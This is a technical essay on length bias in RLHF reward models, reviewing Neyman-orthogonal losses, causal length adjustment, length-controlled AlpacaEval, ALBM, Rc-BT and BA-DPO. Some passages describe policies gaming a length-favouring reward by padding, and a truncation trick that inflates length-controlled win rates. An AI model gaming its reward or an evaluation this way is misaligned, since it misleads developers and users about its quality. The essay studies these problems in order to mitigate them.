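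Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, provide a real example. They learn a reward from raters' choices and from how long each choice took, since slow decisions suggest that the options were nearly tied. Their loss is Neyman orthogonal to errors in the expected response time and in a preliminary estimate of the reward. But the target is the whole reward behind the raters' choices. If raters act on quality plus 0.5L, that sum is the correct answer, and the guarantee covers the length term too. *Rank-Learner* (2026) likewise proves orthogonality for a pairwise cross-entropy loss that resembles the usual reward-model loss. Its nuisance functions are the expected outcomes with and without a treatment and the probability of receiving it, none of which involves length.

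The same point holds in the partially linear model if length and quality swap roles. In Y = θL + g(D) + ε, the target θ is the weight that raters give to length, and the nuisance function g is the effect of quality. The residual-on-residual score is still orthogonal, but it now accurately estimates the length bias, and a reward that includes the term θ̂L reproduces that bias in full.

Conversely, each of the other four properties can hold when Neyman orthogonality fails. The non-orthogonal plug-in estimate in the earlier worked example put the weight on quality at 0.95 instead of 1. If length and V are independent, the reward 0.95V is also independent of length, so it is uncorrelated with length and its conditional mean given length is constant. The reward 0.95D is counterfactually invariant to edits that don't change quality.

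### Two kinds of "first-order"

Part of the confusion is that "first-order insensitivity" can refer to two different derivatives. Neyman orthogonality concerns the derivative with respect to the nuisance function. The other derivative, ∂r/∂L, is with respect to length itself and describes how the score changes as a response gets slightly longer.

If L is standard normal and r is a smooth function of L whose derivative has a finite average, then Cov(r, L) = E[∂r/∂L] by Stein's lemma. Zero correlation then means that the feature derivative averages zero. For r = L² − 1, the derivative is 2L, which is zero at the average length but 6 at three standard deviations above it.

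*Reward Bias Substitution* also uses "first-order" in the feature sense. It treats a feature as spurious if the true reward has no first-order dependence on it. This means that if a small share ε of the audit distribution is moved onto responses that differ only in that feature, the expected true reward changes by an amount that vanishes faster than ε. The definition does not involve a nuisance estimate.

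The two kinds of insensitivity leave different remainders. For the nuisance function, the remainder is the second-order estimation error, which normally shrinks with more data. For the feature, the remainder depends on how far responses move from typical lengths, and optimisation can increase that distance. With r = L² − 1, the average reward is 0 under the reference policy and 9 at t = 0.45, all of it for extreme lengths. If that reward is part of the target, a better estimate of the nuisance function would not reduce it.

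### Choosing the target and the nuisance

For Neyman orthogonality to bear on length bias, the designer has to separate what the reward should pay for from what length adds to raters' choices. One way to write this is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(q(x,y₁) − q(x,y₂) + b(x,L₁) − b(x,L₂)).

The target is q, the reward that the policy will receive. The nuisance function is b, the effect of length on the choice, which may vary with the prompt. If the designer instead targets the sum q + b, orthogonality can protect that target from errors in response times or other quantities, but the length bias remains.

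This separation needs a further rule. A reward model reads the whole response, so q can measure length. Adding L to q and subtracting L from b leaves every choice probability unchanged, so we cannot tell which version is right from any number of ordinary comparisons. For each prompt, the designer could require q to have the same mean at every length. In the earlier example, that would assign all the quality that length predicts to b and leave V as the reward. Or the designer could require q to stay the same under a specified edit, which would keep D but requires edited pairs or assumptions that replace them. Orthogonality cannot make this choice, so the target's definition must include one of the other properties or an equivalent restriction.

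Only then does the Neyman condition have a definite meaning. For the ordinary Bradley–Terry log loss with b included, the mixed derivative is

E[p(1 − p)·Δq·Δb],

where p is the true probability that y₁ wins, and Δq and Δb are small changes in the differences between the two responses' values of q and b. The loss is orthogonal only if this average is zero for every change that the model allows. It generally isn't if quality and length are correlated. Even a constant conditional mean for q does not guarantee it, because the factor p(1 − p) gives close comparisons more weight than lopsided ones. An orthogonal loss therefore usually needs a correction with additional nuisance functions, just as the partially linear model needed the average quality at each length.

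The target must also be the complete reward, not just one weight inside it. Suppose a designer uses the orthogonal method to estimate the weight on quality, θ̂, and then uses θ̂(D − m̂(L)) as the reward, where m̂(L) is the estimated average quality at length L. With the nuisance errors from the worked example, m̂ is too high by 0.1L and θ̂ is about 0.98. The average reward at length L is then −0.098L, a length penalty caused by the error in m̂. Halving the nuisance errors cuts the error in θ̂ to about a quarter but only halves the penalty.

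## Whether length is a nuisance

The first premise of the argument is that the reward model gives longer answers extra reward that the true objective would not. Whether this is true depends on why raters choose longer answers. They may like length itself, they may want the content that long answers contain, or the user may have asked for a long answer.

### Three roles for length

Length is a cue if raters favour it in itself, perhaps because a long answer looks thorough. In that case, removing its effect leaves the part of their preference that comes from content, which is what the designer wants.

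Length is a by-product of useful content if that content takes up space. Suppose that L = C + N, where L is the length of an answer, C is the amount of useful content, N is the amount of padding, and C and N are independent standard normal variables. If raters care only about C, the average value they give to answers of length L is L/2. Subtracting that average leaves C − L/2 = (C − N)/2. The corrected reward is half as sensitive to useful content as the raters are, and it penalises padding that they ignored. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues take this view of AI judges. They split a win rate into desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness and does not depend on length, and "information mass", which depends on length. In their controlled experiments, length affected the verdict by changing the amount of information.

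When a prompt calls for a certain length, explicitly or implicitly, length is part of the request. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of a reward that depends on how far a response is from an ideal conciseness, which is higher for a summary than for creative writing. In a dataset that mixes the two tasks, the preferences for shorter and longer responses can cancel, so a single length correction would have nothing to remove. Making the reward fully invariant to length would do more damage, because an answer that broke a 50-word limit would score the same as one that kept to it.

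Ordinary comparisons cannot separate the first two roles. In the by-product example, the value of answers of length L is normally distributed with mean L/2 and variance 1/2. Now suppose that raters like length itself and value an answer at L/2 + W, where W is a quality unrelated to length and normally distributed with mean zero and variance 1/2. Lengths and choices have the same joint distribution as before, but an extra unit of padding now adds 0.5 to the value instead of nothing. A Neyman-orthogonal loss could help estimate the slope of 1/2 accurately in both cases, but that slope is a bias only in the second.

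A reward model that reads the full text can learn that raters favour detail, but their choices don't show whether they found the detail useful or merely impressive. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) try to use differences between raters to separate legitimate features from spurious ones. They prove that, if raters are varied enough and their rewards are linear in hidden features of the text, a learner can recover the features that all raters use. These are the legitimate features only if every rater uses all the legitimate ones and no spurious feature influences everyone. A bias towards length that all raters share would look the same as a real preference. In a second theorem, the designer names length as the suspect feature and the method keeps only features that are statistically independent of it, which would discard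 useful content that adds length along with the padding.

Counting how often the longer answer wins does not show which role length plays either, because chosen answers could tend to be longer under any of the three. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, found that the chosen answer was longer in 59.8% of their test pairs from OpenAssistant, a dataset of human-ranked conversations. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also found that chosen responses are slightly longer on average.

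### Where models and people disagree

Researchers can test for the cue by editing answers, as Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each feature, they used the RATE rewriting procedure on 100 questions to produce pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. The longer versions were wordier without being more informative. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority choice with those of four open reward models and three AI judges.

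The models chose the wordier answer 60.1% of the time and the list 89.5%. Their choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, averaged over the five features. The reward models' conflict rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but about 15% for lists. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

For wordiness, jargon and vagueness, these results support the first premise, since the models often reward text that people do not prefer. The support is much weaker for lists. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, raters chose the answer with list formatting in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer had it, and the reward models mostly agreed with people on the edited pairs. When Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned the reward models on rewritten pairs to discourage all five features, average disagreement fell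 to 32.5%, but disagreement on lists rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. These disagreement rates probably overstate the bias, because the majority of three votes is a noisy label when people are evenly split.

Reward models can rely on length even more heavily when scoring unedited answers. Cai and colleagues trained several on OpenAssistant. In test pairs, three of the models picked the human-preferred answer 88–96% of the time when it was longer by 100 or more, but only 9–18% of the time when it was shorter by 100 or more. Replacing the prompt with an empty or unrelated one left the models' choice unchanged in more than 85% of pairs. A reward model that makes so little use of the prompt is unlikely to favour a shorter answer when the prompt asks for one.

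### Comparing answers at equal length

If length is only a cue, it makes sense to ask how two systems would compare if their answers were equally long. In causal inference this quantity is a controlled direct effect. Let Y(m, l) be the verdict on model m's answer if its length were fixed at l. The controlled direct effect of replacing a baseline b with m is

E[Y(m, l)] − E[Y(b, l)].

Changing the model while holding length fixed removes any advantage that m gains through length. Length is a mediator here, a variable through which the choice of model affects the verdict.

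The best-known application is a correction to AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(m beats b on x) = σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ·tanh(ΔL/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)·γ_x).

ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh limits the effect of very large differences, γ_x measures the difficulty of the instruction, and the other symbols are fitted weights. The length-controlled win rate is the average predicted probability over the instructions with the length term set to zero.

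The correction makes the benchmark harder to manipulate. Prompting GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or detailed moved its ordinary win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%, but its corrected win rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models (p = 0.07). This suggests that the judge favoured length more than Arena users did, but it doesn't show why those users prefer the answers they do.

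The regression can also remove real quality. In the earlier example, verdicts depend only on useful content. If model m's answers contain one more unit of it on average and are therefore one unit longer, a linear version of the regression gives an expected difference in content of 0.5 + ΔL/2 at a length difference of ΔL. Setting ΔL to zero gives m an advantage of 0.5, although its answers are better by 1. Dubois and colleagues call length an "undesirable" mediator and acknowledge that comparing models as if their answers were equally long is a simplifying assumption.

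They also show how to exploit the correction. Truncating most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, while keeping the strong ones that were about as long as the baseline's, gave an ordinary win rate of 3.7% but a corrected one of 25.9%. The regression had attributed the losses to shortness instead of missing content. Penalising large values of φ reduced the corrected figure to 12.2%. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing only the length limits in the prompts moved one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29%. The paper argues that many questions have no well-defined expected length, in which case it is unclear at what length to compare answers.

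### Additivity and overlap

Adjusting for length in this way relies on two assumptions. One is additivity, which means that the value of a response is the sum of a content term q and a length term b, so an extra 100 words must be worth the same whatever they say. The AI judges that favoured elaboration but marked down filler violate this assumption. Suppose 100 extra words add 1 to the value if they give an example and subtract 1 if they repeat an earlier point. The estimated length effect is +0.6 in a dataset where 80% of the long answers contain examples and −0.6 where only 20% do, but the effect for any individual answer is either +1 or −1.

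Letting b depend on the prompt solves only part of this problem. It can represent a preference for short summaries and long stories, but it can't distinguish length added by an example from length added by repetition in answers to the same prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that a prompt feature cancels in a comparison if it adds the same amount to both rewards. Prompt features therefore matter only when they change the value of something in the response, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue is usually the case.

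The other assumption is overlap, also called positivity, which requires that responses with similar content occur at different lengths. Without such responses, the length-controlled win rate is an extrapolation. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that AlpacaEval does not check for overlap, so a model that always writes more than the baseline can receive an unreliable score. The paper questions one of its own length-controlled win rates, which looked too high next to the same model's score on another benchmark. That model's answers had grown by 1,883 characters on average.

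The overlap assumption fails completely if we condition on the full text of a response, because the text determines its length. The designer has to condition instead on a summary of the content that leaves length free to vary. If the summary is too detailed, it nearly determines length, and the adjustment becomes ill-conditioned. A summary that is too coarse omits content that affects both the length and the choice, so the estimated length effect includes some of the value of that content. Neyman orthogonality doesn't help with choosing the summary. Length-controlled AlpacaEval uses a very coarse one, made up of the model's identity and the difficulty of the instruction.

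Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out these conditions for preference data in general. The prompt and the two responses are the treatment, and the rater's choice is the outcome. Because almost no text occurs twice, they require overlap in hidden features of the text instead of in whole texts, so every combination of features must have a non-zero chance of occurring. Completeness and conciseness are one of their examples of weak overlap, since complete answers are rarely short.

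They measured the effect of weak overlap on accuracy using UltraFeedback, a dataset with scores for truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined a true reward that weighted these scores 1/4 and 3/4, and built training sets in which the two scores were correlated to different degrees. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs of the same kind barely changed, from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs with a negative correlation, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. With a training correlation of 0.6, close to the 0.63 in the full dataset, accuracy on these pairs was 59.7%. The experiment did not involve length, but the same problem should arise for any feature that usually accompanies quality. A standard test set would hardly reveal it, but an optimised policy could produce the unusual combinations on which the reward model fails.

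Adjustment can also fail when the type of user affects both the prompt and the preferred answer. In another of their examples, medical experts ask specialised questions and also prefer detailed, technical answers. The value of detail then depends partly on the user, and a reward model without information about the user may score all answers by the experts' preferences. They tested this kind of confounding with helpfulness and harmlessness as the raters' objectives. When each objective appeared only with its own type of prompt in training, all three of their reward models scored below 55% once the pairings were swapped. More varied training data helped, as did an architecture that kept the raters' objective separate from the features of the text.

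In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee generate response pairs designed to separate content quality from verbosity, which is one way to supply the missing overlap.

### Keeping length where the user wants it

Two methods try to reduce length bias without ignoring requests for a particular length. In *Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation* (ALBM), Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, add three small output layers, or heads, to a language model. One predicts a quality reward q, another a length reward ℓ, and the third reads the prompt and predicts how much length should count. The final reward is

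r(x,y) = q(x,y) + p(x)·ℓ(x,y).

Training penalises correlation between q and length within a batch and encourages correlation between ℓ and length. It also pushes the weight vectors of the q and ℓ heads towards being perpendicular. Bu and colleagues call this orthogonality, but it is a geometric property of the heads, unrelated to Neyman's condition.

They trained 7-billion-parameter Vicuna models on WebGPT and compared ALBM with three alternatives: an ordinary reward model, a second trained on length-balanced data, and ODIN, an earlier method that separates quality from length but does not add length back. They divided the data into "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" pairs. GPT-4o then compared the policy trained on each of the other reward models with the policy trained on the ordinary one.

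| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Failures, length-neutral pairs | Failures, length-sensitive pairs | Mean response length after PPO | Wins / losses against ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 64.2% | 19.5% | 261 | – |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 37.2% | 44.3% | 125 | 25% / 45% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 39.1% | 45.1% | 206 | 28% / 31% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 46.6% | 30.5% | 228 | 37% / 28% |

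Removing length uniformly lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points, and ALBM recovered that loss. ALBM's correlation with length is the closest to zero even though it adds a length reward back. This is possible because length effects that differ between prompts can cancel out in a pooled correlation.

ALBM does not show that the restored length reward is justified. Bu and colleagues assigned pairs to the two groups by the relative lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, not by an independent judgement of what the question needed. The prompt head also learns from the same choices as the rest of the model. If raters rely more on length when they can't check an answer, as with legal questions, p(x) will be larger for those questions and ALBM will preserve the bias. The policy comparison uses only one checkpoint per method, so it cannot show whether over-optimisation occurred later.

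Cai and colleagues handle explicit length instructions with a response-conditioned Bradley–Terry model (Rc-BT), which compares the same response under two prompts instead of two responses to the same prompt. For a chosen response y_w, they add to the prompt a length limit that y_w breaks, giving x₁, and train the model so that r(x,y_w) > r(x₁,y_w). For a rejected response y_l, they add a limit that y_l meets, giving x₂, and train for r(x₂,y_l) > r(x,y_l). Both kinds of pair are necessary, because with only one the model learned to react to the mere presence of a limit, and its accuracy on length instructions was below 50%.

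The same response appears on both sides of each new comparison, so any reward that depends only on its length cancels. These comparisons therefore train the model to follow length instructions but do not directly change a general preference for long answers. Cai and colleagues conjecture that a model becomes less biased towards long answers when it learns to perceive length explicitly, and their results are consistent with this. They used GPT-4o to rewrite the test pairs so that the better answer was shorter in one version and longer in the other. Across six models, ordinary reward models scored 54–61% on these pairs, ODIN 56–68% and Rc-BT 70–73%. On length instructions, Rc-BT scored 85–93%, while ordinary models were close to chance.

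The advantage carried over to policies. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Base after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The prompts set maximum lengths that averaged 180 words, and GPT-4o compared the model's answers with its answers before DPO.

| Training | Answers within the limit | Mean length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
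| Ordinary DPO | 13.6% | 424 | 35.4% |
| DPO with a length penalty | 27.7% | 519 | 47.9% |
| DPO with length limits added to ordinary pairs | 98.8% | 7 | 0.3% |
| Rc-BT version of DPO | 94.5% | 119 | 65.0% |

A general length penalty did little to make the model keep to length limits. Another approach added limits to ordinary preference pairs and reversed the preference when only the rejected answer complied. The resulting answers averaged seven words and were almost always worse. Rc-BT largely avoided both problems, although the win rates may be somewhat biased towards it because the judge's instructions listed conciseness as a criterion.

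### Declaring length irrelevant

A developer can also reject the assumption that raters' preferences determine whether length is a nuisance. The true reward is whatever the developer wants the policy to pursue, and the developer may decide that length should not count even if every rater likes long answers. The first premise is then true by definition, and there is no need to find out which role length plays.

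Optimisation is the best reason to treat length as a nuisance. Dubois and colleagues observe that a feature such as length may predict human preferences at first but become less predictive once developers optimise against the metric. Long answers may contain more useful content today because their writers had more to say, but if a reward model favours length, the policy can produce longer answers without adding that content. A designer might reasonably accept a reward model that is less accurate on existing data if it is harder to exploit.

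People also seem able to judge semantic quality separately from length and format. Cai and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to judge ten items each from the rewritten test set by semantic quality alone, and the volunteers agreed with the labels 90.5% of the time.

The policy still has to define "irrelevant". Requiring the same average reward at every length would penalise useful detail. That detail would be preserved if the same content earned the same reward at any length, but this rule requires pairs of responses edited to differ only in length. Either rule needs an exception for users who ask for a particular length. The evaluation has to follow the same rule as the reward, because judges who value length for itself would score a successful correction as a loss of quality.

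## Preference losses that satisfy the Neyman condition

Since 2025, researchers have applied orthogonal and doubly robust estimation to preference data in several ways, but always with a nuisance function other than length. Each method still shows what a correction term must contain and which errors that term does not correct.

### Response time

To learn from decision times as well as choices, Sawarni and colleagues use the EZ diffusion model from psychology. In this model, evidence follows a random walk whose average speed is r(X), the difference in reward between the two options in the pair X. The rater chooses when the evidence reaches +1 or −1. Let Y be the choice (+1 or −1) and T the decision time. Then

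P(Y = 1 | X) = σ(2r(X)), E[Y | X] = tanh r(X), E[T | X] = tanh r(X) / r(X).

The first equation is the Bradley–Terry model with rewards on a doubled scale. Dividing the second by the third gives r(X) = E[Y | X] / E[T | X]. If t(X) is the average decision time for a pair, this suggests the naive loss

E[(Y − r(X)·t(X))²].

Its minimiser is E[Y | X] / t̂(X), so an estimate of the average time that is 10% too high makes the reward 9% too low. The orthogonal loss adds a correction based on a preliminary reward r̃, which can come from an ordinary logistic fit:

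E[(Y − (T − t(X))·r̃(X) − r(X)·t(X))²].

To check the Neyman condition, we differentiate this loss with respect to r in a direction Δr, which gives −2E[(Y − (T − t)r̃ − rt)·t·Δr]. We then change each nuisance function slightly and evaluate at the truth, where r̃ = r.

- Changing r̃ by Δr̃ contributes 2E[(T − t)·t·Δr̃·Δr]. This is zero because t is the mean of T given X.
- Changing t by Δt contributes −2E[(Y − rT)·Δt·Δr]. This is zero because E[Y | X] = r·E[T | X].

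The naive loss does not satisfy the Neyman condition. Its mixed derivative is 2E[r·t·Δt·Δr], which is zero for every Δt and Δr only if raters are evenly split on every pair.

If r can be any function, the orthogonal loss has an exact solution, and its error is

r̂ − r = (r̃ − r)(t̂ − t) / t̂.

When both nuisance estimates are 10% too high, the reward is off by 0.9% instead of 9%. Sawarni and colleagues prove that with linear rewards the estimator does as well in large samples as one that knows the true average times. This requires the error in t̂ to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), and the product of the two errors to shrink faster than n^(−1/2). They also prove finite-sample bounds for more flexible rewards, including neural networks.

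Much of the improvement over logistic fitting comes from the added decision times rather than from orthogonality. Suppose a model has one parameter and every pair differs in reward by 3, so that raters choose the better option 99.8% of the time. By the paper's variance formulas, fitting to choices alone would need about 34 times as many comparisons to reach the same precision. Only the comparison with the naive loss, which uses the same decision times, shows the effect of orthogonality.

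The orthogonal loss beat both alternatives in all three sets of experiments. Two used synthetic data, one with linear rewards and the other with rewards from random neural networks. The third used images from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 text-to-image examples, with an existing scoring model as the true reward. Sawarni and colleagues simulated the choices and decision times in all three, so the diffusion model of decision-making was correct by construction. They measured squared error and the reward lost by picking the wrong option from new pairs, but did not train a policy against the learned reward.

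Length could affect this model through reading time. The recorded time includes a delay before deliberation starts, and Sawarni and colleagues note that in language tasks this delay may depend on the text. Their loss is only second-order sensitive to errors in the assumed delay, which would help to avoid treating the extra time spent reading a long answer as evidence of a weak preference. If annotators prefer long answers, r would still include that preference.

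### The source of the responses and the judge

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, estimate how often raters would prefer a response from a policy π to one from the reference policy. This total preference is their target. The nuisance functions are g, the probability that a rater prefers one given response to another, and π_ref, the policy that wrote the responses in the dataset. (Developers may not know π_ref if the data came from another model or a mixture of models.)

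The estimate has two parts. The direct part samples responses from π and averages the estimated preference ĝ for them over the responses in the data. The correction adds, for each recorded comparison,

½·(ŵ₁ − ŵ₂)·(Z − ĝ(y₁, y₂)),

where Z is 1 if the rater chose y₁ and 0 otherwise, and ŵ is the ratio of π to the estimated reference policy for each response. With the nuisance estimates held fixed, the bias of the sum is E[(ŵ₁ − w₁)(g − ĝ)]. It is zero if either estimate is right, which is the property called double robustness, and it has no first-order term in either error. Xu and colleagues then choose the policy that maximises this estimate minus a KL penalty. They report better and more robust performance than existing algorithms, and the method does not need the Bradley–Terry model to be correct.

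The same idea can correct an AI judge. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) combines many AI labels with a few human ones. Its first method, debiased direct preference optimisation (DDPO), starts with the ordinary DPO loss on the AI labels. On the comparisons that humans also labelled, it computes the loss under each set of labels and subtracts the difference. A weight w adjusts for differences between the responses that humans labelled and those that only the AI labelled. The error in the average loss is then a product of the error in w and the error in the judge's preference probabilities.

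Their second method, debiased identity preference optimisation (DIPO), has the same target as Xu and colleagues' method and uses a similar correction, with the AI judge supplying ĝ. Its regret bound contains the product of the judge's error and the error in the estimated source of the responses. The theory assumes that the judge's error shrinks towards zero. A fixed judge with a persistent bias towards long answers violates this assumption, so any error in the weights has a first-order effect.

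To test both methods, Xia and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels at random and restored the correct label for a random 20% of the pairs. For sentiment, the table gives win rates against the model before preference training. For summaries and dialogue, it gives win rates against the dataset's reference response, with sampling at temperature 0.1.

| Method and task | Trained on mixed labels | Debiased | Trained on correct labels only |
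|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO, film-review sentiment | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| DDPO, summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| DDPO, dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| DIPO, film-review sentiment | 79.9% | 87.4% | 96.4% |
| DIPO, summaries | 66.2% | 71.7% | 85.3% |
| DIPO, dialogue | 57.2% | 60.3% | 64.8% |

DDPO closes most of the gap, while DIPO closes between a fifth and a half of it. Random flips are an easy case, however, because they turn a preference probability g into 0.4 + 0.2g, which weakens every preference by the same factor and favours no feature of the text. A harder test of DDPO used a small model's labels for the AI feedback and a larger model's for the human feedback. The two models agreed on 62% of pairs. DDPO reached 79.1%, against 72.3% for mixed labels and 83.7% for the larger model's labels alone. The small model may well have had a length bias, but the experiment did not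 isolate one.

These corrections can reduce a judge's length bias only to the level of the human raters. If a judge picks the longer answer 70% of the time and humans pick it 60% of the time, a perfect correction lowers the judge's rate to 60%, whether or not the humans had good reasons for their choices.

The advantage of Xu and colleagues' method and DIPO over an ordinary reward model is that their correction targets the responses of the policy under evaluation. But the correction's weights are unstable. If the policy is at a KL divergence of K nats from the policy that generated the data, the average squared weight is at least e^K. At 6 nats this is about 400, so 100,000 comparisons give the correction term an effective sample size of at most about 250. Both methods clip large weights to limit the variance. Clipping makes the weights wrong for the responses that optimisation has made much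 more common, so the estimate for those responses again depends on the uncorrected ĝ.

### An unknown link function

The Bradley–Terry model fixes the link function, which converts a difference in reward into a probability of choice. In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) treats the link function as unknown but increasing. The target is the policy with the highest average reward within a fixed divergence from the reference policy.

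Under a KL constraint, each candidate policy gives every pair of responses an index, the difference between their values of log(π/π_ref). The orthogonalised version of the method estimates the link by regressing raters' choices on this index, then searches for the policy that maximises the likelihood under that estimate. At the true policy, the score is the error in predicting each choice multiplied by the difference between the index's gradient and the average gradient among pairs with the same index. An error in the link depends only on the index, so its first-order effect averages to zero, and Kallus notes that the remaining sensitivity is quadratic. Proof-of-concept experiments on synthetic data, and with a Qwen3 model on UltraFeedback, illustrate the method's robustness to a misspecified link.

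A flexible link function cannot account for a length bias, because it assigns the same choice probability to any two pairs with the same index, whatever the lengths of their responses. Any systematic preference for length therefore ends up in the reward.

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) also uses debiased estimation, in this case to estimate average ranking scores for a set of language models on a leaderboard. Its nuisance functions are the probability of each verdict given the prompt and the probability that a pair of models was selected for comparison. The Bradley–Terry version includes a term for the order in which the two answers appear, which is loosely analogous to a length term. But the method ranks existing models and does not train a reward.

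### BA-DPO: a declared length bias

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, come closer, because in their method length itself can be the nuisance. The developer declares an attribute, and δ is 1 for a response that has it and 0 otherwise. Annotator k then chooses according to

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) + θ_k(δ₁ − δ₂)),

where θ_k is the annotator's bias towards the attribute. As in ordinary DPO, the reward r is β·log(π/π_ref), so training the policy trains the reward. Bias-adjusted DPO (BA-DPO) fits the policy and the biases together by maximum likelihood. Only the policy is kept, without the bias terms. A simpler variant uses one shared bias for everyone.

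The main test on real annotators used MultiPref, with 30,847 judgments by 227 people after ties were removed. For length, δ is 1 if a response has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. Such a response appears in 58.7% of the judgments and wins 73% of those, which gives a log-odds bias of log(0.73/0.27) = 0.99. This figure counts every win of the longer response as bias, even when it won on quality. The bias learned in joint training was lower, at about 0.8 for a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 0.7 for an 8-billion-parameter one.

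Ferrara and colleagues do not claim that their estimator is Neyman-orthogonal, and it isn't. For a change Δr in the reward difference and a change Δθ in the shared bias, the mixed derivative given earlier for the log loss becomes

Δθ·E[p(1 − p)·Δr·(δ₁ − δ₂)].

If the attribute is markdown, the policy can raise the reward of every response that contains it by the same amount. Then Δr is proportional to δ₁ − δ₂, and the average is positive. If the attribute is length, a reward that rises with the number of tokens makes Δr only roughly proportional to δ₁ − δ₂, because δ depends on the other response in the pair. The same judgments also train both the policy and the biases, so there is no cross-fitting.

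More fundamentally, the data do not determine the target, just as ordinary comparisons could not separate q from b. Ferrara and colleagues prove that one can infer from the judgments how biased annotators are relative to one another, but not how much of a shared preference is bias.

In practice, the speed of training determines whether the biases or the policy absorb the shared preference. The biases start at zero with a learning rate of 0.01, while the small model's policy starts at the reference with a learning rate of 0.0000005, so the biases absorb most of the preference first. In an experiment with planted biases, Ferrara and colleagues signed answers with names and simulated 60 annotators who, on average, favoured woman-coded and black-coded names. Ordinary DPO raised the probability of a woman-coded name from 0.50 to 0.96, while BA-DPO with a shared bias held it to 0.55. But when they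 trained a low-rank adapter at four times the chosen learning rate, the share of the shift that BA-DPO removed fell from 93% to 72% for woman-coded names and from 84% to 55% for black-coded names. The estimated bias towards woman-coded names barely changed.

The next table shows the policies' results on MultiPref with length declared. R-DPO adds a length penalty to DPO, and SamPO equalises the number of tokens that count towards each response's reward. The accuracy gap is the policy's accuracy in predicting held-out judgments where one response is markedly longer, minus its accuracy on the rest. A positive gap suggests that the policy has learned the annotators' preference for longer responses, and a negative gap suggests overcorrection.

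| Training | Tokens, 0.5B model | Accuracy gap, 0.5B | Tokens, 8B model | Accuracy gap, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 0.126 | 378 | 0.095 |
| BA-DPO, shared bias | 341 | 0.019 | 344 | 0.034 |
| BA-DPO, bias per annotator | 335 | 0.001 | 347 | 0.046 |
| R-DPO | 311 | −0.040 | 317 | −0.038 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.088 | 383 | 0.061 |

BA-DPO removed about half of the extra length at the same divergence from the reference. The small accuracy gaps suggest that the remaining length mostly reflects something other than the declared bias, but these gaps come from existing responses, not from what the trained policy writes. A reward model judge scored the 8B policy 6.1 after BA-DPO and 6.5 after DPO, against 4.9 for the reference. The judge's scores rise with length, so the 0.4 difference between BA-DPO and DPO could reflect lower quality or only shorter responses.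 Each policy had a single optimisation setting, β = 0.1 for 1,000 steps, so it is unclear whether true reward would fall under stronger optimisation.

Formatting behaved differently from length. Responses with markdown were favoured about as strongly as long ones (log-odds 0.98), but DPO raised the small model's markdown rate by only 0.035, which is within the noise. The accuracy gap for formatting was 0.066 under DPO and almost zero under BA-DPO. Correcting length alone did not fix formatting. At its originally published strength, R-DPO cut answers to 138 tokens but raised the markdown rate to 0.70, compared with 0.62 under DPO.

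Leaving out an attribute can also weaken the correction for a declared one. When only the woman-coded names in the planted data were declared, BA-DPO removed 28% of the shift toward those names instead of 89%, and the preference for black-coded names barely changed. The policy had learned to sign with names that were both woman-coded and black-coded.

### A length weight of zero

Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, reports a simulation in which double machine learning seems to remove a length bias completely. A hidden variable U, the user's engagement, raises both the quality of the content C and the length L. Human preference is Y = 2C + ε, so length has no direct effect on it. The reward model's inputs are length and a noisy measure of content, Ĉ = C + noise. Least squares gives length a weight of about 0.53, which a policy could exploit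 by padding its responses. When Fokoué partials length out of both Ĉ and Y, the reported length weight is about zero.

The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem for linear regression explains the zero. Regressing Y and Ĉ separately on L, then regressing the residuals of Y on the residuals of Ĉ, gives the same coefficient on Ĉ as regressing Y on Ĉ and L together. Linear partialling-out therefore leaves the weight on content unchanged. The final regression has no length coefficient because length is not one of its inputs.

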